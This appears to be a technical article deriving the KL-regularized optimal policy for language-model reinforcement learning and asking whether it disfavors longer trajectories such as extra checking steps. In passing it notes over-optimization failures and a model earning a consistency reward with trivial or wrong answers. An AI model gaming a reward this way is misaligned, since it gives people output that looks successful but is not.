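# The KL-regularized optimal policy and long trajectories: when a reward-weighted reference distribution disfavors extra steps

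## Language models as policies and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and often use reinforcement learning in later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In many versions, developers also penalize the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, usually saved just before the reinforcement learning began. They usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the method is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

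The reward and the penalty together determine how often an ideally trained model would give each answer. Their effect on length is much less obvious. A model that reasons for ten thousand words, or an agent that takes forty actions in a computer terminal, has far more chances to drift from the reference model than a model that answers in one word. We can work out mathematically whether the penalty therefore favors short answers and short courses of action, but we first need to define some terms.

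### The probability of a whole text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes a stop token, which ends the text when drawn. The complete sequence, including the stop token, is called a trajectory, or a response when it is a single text.

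In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is an action, and the policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied these terms to networks that composed melodies and wrote out the structures of molecules. The stop token can also be treated as an ordinary action, as it is in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a model should abandon a line of reasoning and makes stopping the only action available at the length limit.

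Each token depends on everything before it, so the probability of a trajectory $y$ with $T$ tokens is a product:

$$\pi(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

(The prompt is a further condition in every factor. Leaving it out of the notation does no harm as long as the comparison stays within one prompt.)

No factor exceeds one, so a text's probability can only fall as it grows, and it falls quickly. If the drawn tokens have a typical probability of 0.7, a text of 200 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-31}$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, also notes that a model rarely gives any single token a probability of exactly zero, yet whole sequences can be astronomically improbable. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an event of probability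 $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log p$ nats. This is 0.69 nats for the result of a fair coin flip, 4.6 for a one-in-a-hundred token, and about 71 for the 200-token text.

A complete trajectory, unlike a partial one, ends with a stop token, whose probability counts towards the total. Individual longer texts are usually less probable than shorter ones, but a longer text can be more probable when stopping earlier would be odd. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France. It might begin with "The" with probability 0.3 and then stop with probability 0.00001, which gives the two-token trajectory a probability of three in a million. The full sentence "The capital of France is Paris." has eight tokens, including its stop token. If the six tokens after "The" have probability 0.9 each and the stop token has probability 0.95, the sentence has a probability of about 0.15, some fifty thousand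 times that of the fragment.

For an agent that uses tools, it is often more natural to count actions than tokens. An action might be one terminal command, which may contain hundreds of tokens. The terminal's output enters the state but does not come from the model. Given the same state and command, this output has the same probability under both policies being compared, so it cancels in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities.

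### Reward, divergence and the objective

In the simplest arrangement the reward is terminal, meaning the whole trajectory receives one score at its end. *Euston* (2026), an experiment in training a model not to agree with false mathematical claims, gives 1 if the final boxed answer matches the correct label and 0 otherwise. A correct answer gets the same reward after three thousand tokens as after thirty. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which would by itself favor quick solutions, but language-model training commonly omits the discount. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets the discount factor to 1, which means no discount. With a terminal reward and no discount, any preference for short trajectories must have another source.

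The penalty compares the trained policy $\pi$ with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over trajectories drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of each trajectory's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Because the samples come from the trained policy, the divergence is large when that policy often produces texts that the reference would almost never produce. It usually increases only modestly when the trained policy stops producing some of the reference's texts.

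Suppose the reference model chooses between two replies with equal probability. If training shifts the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives the first reply, the divergence is 0.69 nats. If the reference model had given that reply only once in a thousand times, the divergence would be 6.9 nats.

The training objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward:

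$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence, so its effect depends on the scale of the reward. *Euston* uses a coefficient of 0.001 with a reward of at most 1, so by the formula a policy could diverge by a thousand nats before the penalty outweighed the reward for a correct answer. Many training programs average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, which changes the amount subtracted per nat. In one experiment with continuations of 24 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a total divergence of 8 nats, or a third of a nat per token. At that divergence, the trained model's texts are about three thousand times more probable under the trained model than under the original, measured by the geometric mean.

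### What the penalty is for

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL-regularized objective to work on optimal control by Kappen and by Todorov in the mid-2000s. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence models because they had two sources of guidance and fully trusted neither. A network trained only on melodies produced tunes that wandered and repeated themselves, and rules of music theory, used as a reward, could not capture what makes a melody good. Keeping the new policy near the old network let the rules correct some of its habits while preserving the rest of what it had learned. They saw a second benefit in the penalty's entropy term, which rewards variety.

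Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. They replaced hand-written rules with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of several texts people prefer. The penalty acted as an entropy bonus and kept the policy in the region where the reward model's predictions were valid. In the tasks where people judged only style, it was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. They wrote that optimizing the style reward with no constraint would lead to incoherent text. Similar failures still occur when a model over-optimizes its reward. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, lists repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

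In the 2019 style tasks, every continuation had exactly 24 tokens, so the results could not have shown a penalty on long responses.

The drawback of this protection is that the penalty for regularly using a token grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that token approaches zero. *CARE-RFT* (2026) argues that new reasoning strategies would have to come from such tokens. In its experiments, the penalty preserved the model's factual accuracy and confidence calibration, but the model trained without it improved more on a mathematics benchmark.

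### Who still uses it in 2026

Most implementations of training on human preferences still use the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's chapter. Practice is far more divided where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. One of the original reasons for the penalty was that a learned reward model fails away from its training data, which doesn't apply when a program checks the answer instead. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument and adds that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed to run a second model.

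Several recent recipes have dropped the KL penalty. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing it from the model's reasoning stage to speed up improvement. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, set $\beta$ to zero when training agents to work in a terminal, with trajectories of up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens. Lambert, a co-author of *Tmax*, explains why in the course slides *Lecture 10*, where he reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He adds that developers of agents now worry more about drift between the policy being updated and the slightly older or numerically different copy that generates the samples. They handle that drift by other means.

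Others keep a weak penalty or let it fade. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts the penalty at 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 training steps, and removes it after 80. Without any penalty, the policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low. With the fading penalty, accuracy kept rising well past the point where the other run leveled off. This comparison used one small model, but it agrees with what Lambert says about collapse.

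Moonshot AI's Kimi models are harder to classify because descriptions of K2 differ. Lambert lists the recipes from K2 to K3 as having no penalty and no reference policy, while *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes K1.5 and K2 as penalizing departures from a reference that is updated along with the policy each round. Under both accounts, no penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed starting point throughout training.

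When $\beta$ is zero, the objective no longer includes the reference model, so any tendency toward short or long answers must have some other cause. Most preference training and part of the training for reasoning still use a fixed reference and a positive $\beta$. In those cases, whether the penalty favors short or long answers remains an open question.

### Two intuitions about an extra step

The probability of a trajectory is a product over tokens, so the logarithm inside the divergence is a sum over tokens:

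$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

Training code computes it this way. It scores each generated token under both models, adds up each model's log-probabilities, and subtracts one total from the other.

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so a longer text would seem to incur a larger penalty. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reasons this way about models that check their own work. It divides a reasoning trace into stretches of text and the single decisions between them, and notes that if every token contributes a term of similar size, a stretch of 100 to 500 tokens accumulates about a hundred times as much penalty as one decision. The intuition is strongest for a policy that has become completely predictable. If the trained model always writes the same 200-token text,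 its own log-probability for that text is zero, so the penalty equals the text's negative log-probability under the reference model, which is 71 nats in the earlier example. Each further token adds to the penalty unless the reference model was certain of it. On this view, the penalty discourages length, and a policy trained under it should find shorter ways to the same reward.

On the opposing view, only departures from the reference model contribute to the penalty, however long the response is, because a term in the sum is zero whenever the two models give the drawn token the same probability. A model might make one unusual choice at the start of a response and then continue exactly as the reference model would have continued from there. Only the first token then contributes to the penalty, even if five thousand more follow and their exact wording is improbable. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*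 (2026) points out that terms in the sum can even be negative, because the sampled log-ratio, although correct on average, falls below zero when the trained policy gives the drawn token less probability than the reference did.

Jaques and colleagues tried both ways of computing the penalty. Their simplest method added the chosen token's log-probability under the original network to the reward at each step. A log-probability is never positive, so this lowered the reward for every token the original network was uncertain about, even when the new policy was identical to the original. Their KL-control methods also subtracted the new policy's log-probability, so the two terms canceled when both policies gave the token the same probability.

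The cancellation shows that the penalty is not a fixed amount per token. It doesn't show how large the penalty is for a long trajectory whose extra steps the reference model would rarely take, or whether a policy that maximizes the objective would take those steps. The two intuitions lead to different predictions, for example, about an agent that could submit a repair immediately or first run twenty more tests for the same reward. Answering these questions requires the maximizing policy itself, which has an exact formula for this objective.

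## The optimal policy in closed form

The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over trajectories drawn from the policy $\pi$, so they combine into a single average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

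This is almost a KL divergence. The denominator multiplies each trajectory's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, but these products don't generally sum to one, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The normalizer $Z$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Replacing the product in the objective with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$, and taking the constant $\log Z$ out of the average, gives

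$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Therefore, $\pi^*$ is the objective's only maximizer, and the maximum value is $\beta\log Z$. Any other policy falls short of that maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out.

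A KL divergence is never negative because $\log u\le u-1$, with equality only at $u=1$. Setting $u=\pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ and averaging over $\pi$ gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\le 0$, with equality only if the ratio is 1 for every trajectory. Dymetman (2026) emphasizes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the proof needs only this inequality, not calculus or convexity. He adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered a formula that control theorists already had.

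Physicists call a distribution of this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and it can also be read as a Bayesian posterior with the reference model as the prior. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference, referred to below as the "tilted distribution". Training averages the objective over many prompts, each with its own $Z$ and $\pi^*$.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a question, each with one fixed wording: a wrong answer, a correct answer, or a correct answer after a long check of the working. Their reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A reward of 1 then multiplies a response's weight by $e^{2}$, or about 7.39.

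| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| Correct, with check | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The weights add up to $Z\approx 3.56$, and dividing each weight by this sum gives the last column. The maximum of the objective is $0.5\log 3.56$, or about 0.63. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.83 and a penalty of 0.20.

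Other policies score lower. The reference model has no penalty, but its reward is only 0.40. A policy that never gives the wrong answer and splits its probability 3:1 between the correct ones gets the full reward of 1, but a penalty of 0.46 reduces its score to 0.54. A policy that always gives the plain correct answer also gets a reward of 1, but its penalty is 0.60, so it scores 0.40, about the same as the reference.

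The optimal policy still answers wrongly 17% of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the optimum leaves some probability on wrong responses for any positive $\beta$. Removing the last of that probability would increase the divergence penalty by more than it increased the expected reward.

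### When the formula holds

The derivation requires $Z$ to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is when there are finitely many trajectories or the reward has an upper bound. The first condition holds for a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, and the second holds for any reward based only on correctness.

The condition can fail if the reward grows with length and length is unlimited. Suppose the reward is $c$ per token and the reference model stops after each token with probability 0.01. Each additional token then lowers the log-probability of the text's length by only about 0.01 nats. If $c$ is greater than about $0.01\beta$, $Z$ is infinite and the objective has no maximum, because a policy can always increase it by writing longer texts. With a length limit, an optimal policy exists, but its most probable length is the limit.

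The optimal policy also stays within the reference model's support, the set of trajectories to which the reference gives positive probability, because giving any other trajectory positive probability would make the divergence infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the extreme case where the reference model never succeeds at a task with a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy is the reference model itself. In practice, success is usually extremely rare but possible.

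The maximization above is over all probability distributions, but a real network uses the same fixed number of parameters for every prompt and may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. In that case, the identity still determines the best attainable policy, which has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ averaged over prompts. Like the penalty itself, this divergence usually increases only modestly when a policy leaves out part of what $\pi^*$ contains. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) attributes the loss of variety in trained models to this property. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) disagrees about the main cause, arguing that a flexible enough model can match $\pi^*$ closely and that $\pi^*$ itself has little variety with common settings. Both effects could operate in the same training run,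 but only the low variety of $\pi^*$ follows from the formula.

Finally, the policy must be the only source of randomness in a trajectory. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, observes that plain text generation satisfies this condition, but an agent's tool use satisfies it only if each tool's output is fully determined by what came before.

### Comparing two trajectories

Computing $Z$ for a real model would mean summing over every possible text. Comparing two trajectories doesn't require it, because $Z$ cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. Taking the logarithm of that ratio gives the log-odds identity, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as their main tool:

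$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The left side measures how strongly the optimal policy favors $y_1$ over $y_2$. It equals the same measure for the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. The equation has no length term, so the number of tokens can matter only through the reference probabilities or a reward that depends on length.

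When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the odds stay the same as under the reference policy. In the example, the plain correct answer is three times as probable as the checked one both before and after training. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds for every positive $\beta$. Weakening the penalty makes correct answers more common as a group, but it doesn't change the odds between a rare correct answer and a common one.

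At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a trajectory's odds against another by $e^{100}$, which is more than $10^{43}$. A large enough gap in reference log-likelihood in favor of the other trajectory can still outweigh this, since each nat offsets $\beta$ units of reward. The two are equally probable under $\pi^*$ when the difference in reward equals $\beta$ times that gap.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward options. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. Dividing the reward difference of 0.25 by the log-probability difference of 1.90 nats gives $\beta\approx 0.13$ as the point where the policy's preference should switch. The trained policy preferred the option with the higher reference probability at $\beta=0.15$ and the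 one with the higher reward at $\beta=0.10$.

The same arithmetic applies to whole groups of trajectories that share a reward. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's probability of success on a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Summing $\pi^*$ over all the successful trajectories gives the optimal policy's probability of success, $p^*$, which satisfies

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

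This is the single-attempt case of a formula that Matrenok and colleagues derive for policies that may try a problem several times. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of success rise by 10 nats under the optimal policy. A success rate of one in a thousand becomes about 96%, but a rate of one in a million becomes only about 2%.

The reward can also depend on the reference probabilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies a model whose reward for a response is the log-probability that the reference model gives it. By the log-odds identity, this reward multiplies every log-likelihood gap by $1+1/\beta$, which is 3 when $\beta=0.5$. The reward therefore makes an improbable response even rarer, whereas the KL penalty alone would leave the gap unchanged.

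### Every trajectory has the same net return

A trajectory's net return is its reward minus its own share of the penalty, $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. The objective is the average of this quantity. Under the optimal policy, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))=r(y)/\beta-\log Z$, and therefore

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z$$

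The right side is the same for every trajectory in the reference's support. In the example, each correct response becomes about 2.08 times as probable as it was under the reference, so its penalty is 0.37, which leaves 0.63 of its reward of 1. The wrong response has a reward of 0, but it becomes less probable than it was under the reference, so its log-ratio is negative and its penalty is −0.63. Subtracting that penalty from the reward also gives 0.63.

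The net returns are equal at the optimum. If one trajectory had a higher net return than another, the policy could improve the objective by moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one. This shift would reduce the higher net return and increase the lower one, and the policy could keep improving the objective this way until the two were equal.

*EXACT* (2026), which adapts responses to individual users, reaches the same condition with calculus. It derives $\pi^*$ by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each response, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. The multiplier is the same for every response, so the net returns must be equal. In that derivation, $\pi^*$ is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

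Under the optimal policy, every response to a given prompt has the same net return, $\beta\log Z$, so the penalty on a response is $r(y)-\beta\log Z$ and depends only on its reward. Two correct responses with the same reward therefore carry the same total penalty, even if one has ten tokens and the other ten thousand. They can still differ in probability, because their reference probabilities can differ.

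Some training methods fit the formula for $\pi^*$ directly, whereas PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, improve the policy by estimating the gradient of the objective. Zhang trains the policy to reduce the squared error in the net-return equation, using the policy that generated the samples as the reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, uses the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy with the same support as the reference is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, so the policy's own probabilities can replace a reward model. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the comparison between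 two responses. The unknown $\beta\log Z$ is such a constant, so these methods can compare responses without computing it.

### Large, small and zero penalties

The optimal policy depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect on it as halving $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, $r/\beta$ approaches zero, every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ approaches 1, and the optimal policy approaches the reference model. The three-response example shows the change from a strong penalty to a weak one:

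| $\beta$ | Wrong | Correct | Correct, with check | Maximum of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.576 | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.91 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of any trajectory with less than the highest reward also approaches zero, because its weight shrinks exponentially relative to the weight of the best ones. The limit is the reference model restricted to the highest-reward trajectories in its support, with their relative odds unchanged. In the example, the limiting probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Kruszewski and colleagues prove the result for pass-or-fail rewards and point out that the limit is the closest policy to the reference model in KL divergence among those that always answer correctly. Even with a weak penalty, the policy favors whichever of two equally rewarded trajectories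 is more likely under the reference model.

At $\beta=0$ the formula would divide by zero, and the objective reduces to the expected reward. A policy that always gives the plain correct answer, one that always adds the check, and any mixture of the two all earn 1, so all are optimal. The objective therefore does not determine how often a trained model takes the longer route.

The training algorithm and the starting point determine which of these policies a real run reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting model even without a KL penalty. They proved that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient training converges to the solution closest to the starting model in KL divergence, which is also the limiting policy as $\beta$ approaches zero.

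Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. Reinforcement learning damaged the network's earlier skill at recognizing clothing less than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels did. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network did even less damage, which suggests that reinforcement learning had come near the closest solution without reaching it. However, Kruszewski and colleagues write that with $\beta$ at zero, no safeguard remains to preserve variety. The tendency to stay close to the original network that Shenfeld and colleagues describe comes from how the algorithm samples and updates, so changing the algorithm could remove it even if the objective stayed the same.

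## Comparing a short and a long trajectory under the optimum

Suppose a model has just finished answering a mathematics problem. It can stop, or check its working and then stop. The log-odds identity compares these two trajectories under the tilted distribution. Both have the same tokens through the end of the answer, so only the tokens after it affect the comparison.

### The gap after the trajectories part

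Let $h$ be the shared text and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ the extra tokens in the longer trajectory. The probability of $h$ is a factor in both trajectories, so it cancels from their ratio. The probabilities of the two stop tokens remain, because they follow different texts. The log-likelihood gap $\Delta$, which is the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{short}})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{long}})$, is therefore

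$$\Delta=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid h,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{stop}\mid h,a_1,\dots,a_n)+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{stop}\mid h)$$

The gap is the total surprisal of the extra tokens and the stop token after them, minus the surprisal of stopping at $h$, where the shorter trajectory ends. For an agent with deterministic tools, each tool output has probability 1 and adds nothing to the gap.

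By the log-odds identity, the optimal policy's log-odds of the longer trajectory against the shorter one are $-\Delta$ plus the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. With equal rewards, the optimal policy disfavors the longer trajectory exactly as much as the reference model does, for any $\beta$. If stopping at $h$ would be unusual enough, as in the earlier example about the capital of France, $\Delta$ is negative and both favor the longer trajectory.

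GX-Chen and colleagues checked the equal-reward result in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One correct output was 15 times as probable as another under the reference, and the ratio was still 15 after training. They also show that the result holds when the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ instead. The optimum is then $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda-r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as under the reference.

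When two responses receive the same reward, their relative odds under the optimal policy are the same as under the reference model, whose probabilities are a poor guide to quality. On six benchmarks, Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found no consistent correlation between probability and correctness among different responses to the same prompt. A model's low probability for a careful check is therefore weak evidence that the check is useless.

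### Many likely steps and one unlikely step

We can infer little about the gap from the number of extra steps unless we also know their probabilities. If each of a hundred extra tokens has probability 0.99 under the reference, each has a surprisal of about 0.01 nats, for a total of about 1.0 nat. A single token with probability one in a million has a surprisal of 13.8 nats, as much as 1,375 of the likely tokens.

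The two trajectories are equally probable under the optimum when the longer one's reward is higher by $\beta\Delta$, the break-even reward. The table gives the break-even reward for two values of $\beta$, assuming stopping is equally probable after either text.

| Extra tokens | Gap (nats) | Break-even reward, $\beta=0.05$ | Break-even reward, $\beta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at probability 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
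| 1 at probability 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 at probability 0.99 | 50.3 | 2.5 | 0.05 |

Developers have used both of these values of $\beta$. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports 0.05 for its final 8-billion-parameter model trained on checkable answers, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model that could write up to 32,768 tokens. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains models to give consistent answers to paraphrased questions. It uses 0.05 for long answers that cannot be checked against a correct one, because the model could otherwise earn the reward with answers that agree but are trivial or wrong.

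Counting the stop tokens can reverse the result in the first row of the table. If the first extra token has probability 0.99, the probability of stopping there instead was at most 0.01, a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats. Suppose the probability was exactly 0.01, and the reference stops with probability 0.9 after the hundred extra tokens. The gap is then $1.0+0.1-4.6$, or about −3.5 nats, which makes the longer trajectory 33 times as probable as the shorter one. This reversal need not happen with the one-in-a-million token, because the reference might well have stopped with probability 0.9 where that token appears. A continuation made up entirely of likely tokens usually begins where stopping would have been premature.

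With a pass-or-fail reward, the rewards of two trajectories differ by either 0 or 1, so the intermediate differences in the table never occur for a single pair. If only the longer trajectory passes, it is more probable under the optimum as long as the gap in reference log-probability is below $1/\beta$. That limit is 20 nats at $\beta=0.05$, which covers one token with a probability of one in a million but not two. At $\beta=0.001$ the limit is 1,000 nats, which covers 72 such tokens.

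A reward advantage can also be expressed as the number of extra tokens it offsets. In the earlier simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, where the preference switched at $\beta\approx 0.132$, the gap of 1.90 nats is about the log-probability lost over 190 tokens at probability 0.99 each. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.1 offsets 100 nats, which is nearly 10,000 extra tokens at probability 0.99 each, or seven at one in a million.

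### The cost of real reasoning tokens

Real reasoning text contains both kinds of token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each position in more than a million tokens of reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote about competition mathematics problems. Entropy here is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities at that position. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which is less than the surprisal of the tokens with probability 0.99 above. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" or "suppose", while low-entropy tokens mostly completed a word or expression.

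*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that average token log-probability rose steadily from the start of a response to its end. A hundred extra tokens late in a long response may therefore lower the response's log-probability less than a hundred near its start.

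Even so, the uncertain tokens add up over a long passage. If 20% of tokens have an entropy above 0.672, the average over all tokens is at least 0.13 nats, so a passage of 1,000 tokens drawn from the model has an average negative log-probability of at least 134 nats. If the check in the opening example were that long, its break-even reward would be about 6.7 at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.13 at $\beta=0.001$. The larger figure is several times the range of a pass-or-fail reward. This calculation is correct for any one specific check, but it greatly understates how often the model writes checks in general. It would imply that a model trained with the stronger penalty should hardly ever write a long check, even though its reference model may write them routinely.

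### A task with two correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the equal-reward case on a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 with equal probability and to give its answer in a prescribed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of $\beta$ and random seeds. Most runs earned nearly the full reward, but with the ordinary objective all but one ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. In most cases the number was 1, which the model had already favored before this training.

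The paper presents the result as a consequence of the optimal policy. The direction of the result is consistent with that, but its size doesn't follow from the formula. If 70% of the reference policy's valid answers were 1, then 70% of the optimal policy's should be too. The runs that settled on 2 moved toward the answer that the reference policy gave less often.

One likely reason is that the objective is nearly the same for these policies when $\beta$ is small. In the hypothetical 70% case, always answering 1 adds 0.36 nats of divergence compared with keeping the 70–30 split. At $\beta=0.001$ this lowers the objective by 0.00036, which random variation in the training samples could easily outweigh.

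*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a second reason, which applies when the network cannot represent the optimum exactly. Its example has five outputs, three of them valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference's proportions among the valid outputs. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. For small enough $\beta$ (below about 0.064 here), the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective because the extra five percentage points of validity outweigh the lost variety. A training run could therefore end with only short answers or only long ones even when the optimum contains both.

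### A remedy that pays back the gap

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that every good response is equally probable under the optimum. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the responses in a training batch that reach the threshold, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, $z$. Every other good response $y$ then receives the reward

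$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

The term in parentheses is the log-likelihood gap between the anchor and the response. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$. The response's reference probability cancels, so all good responses have the same weight. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards, and among these, the policy stays close to the reference.

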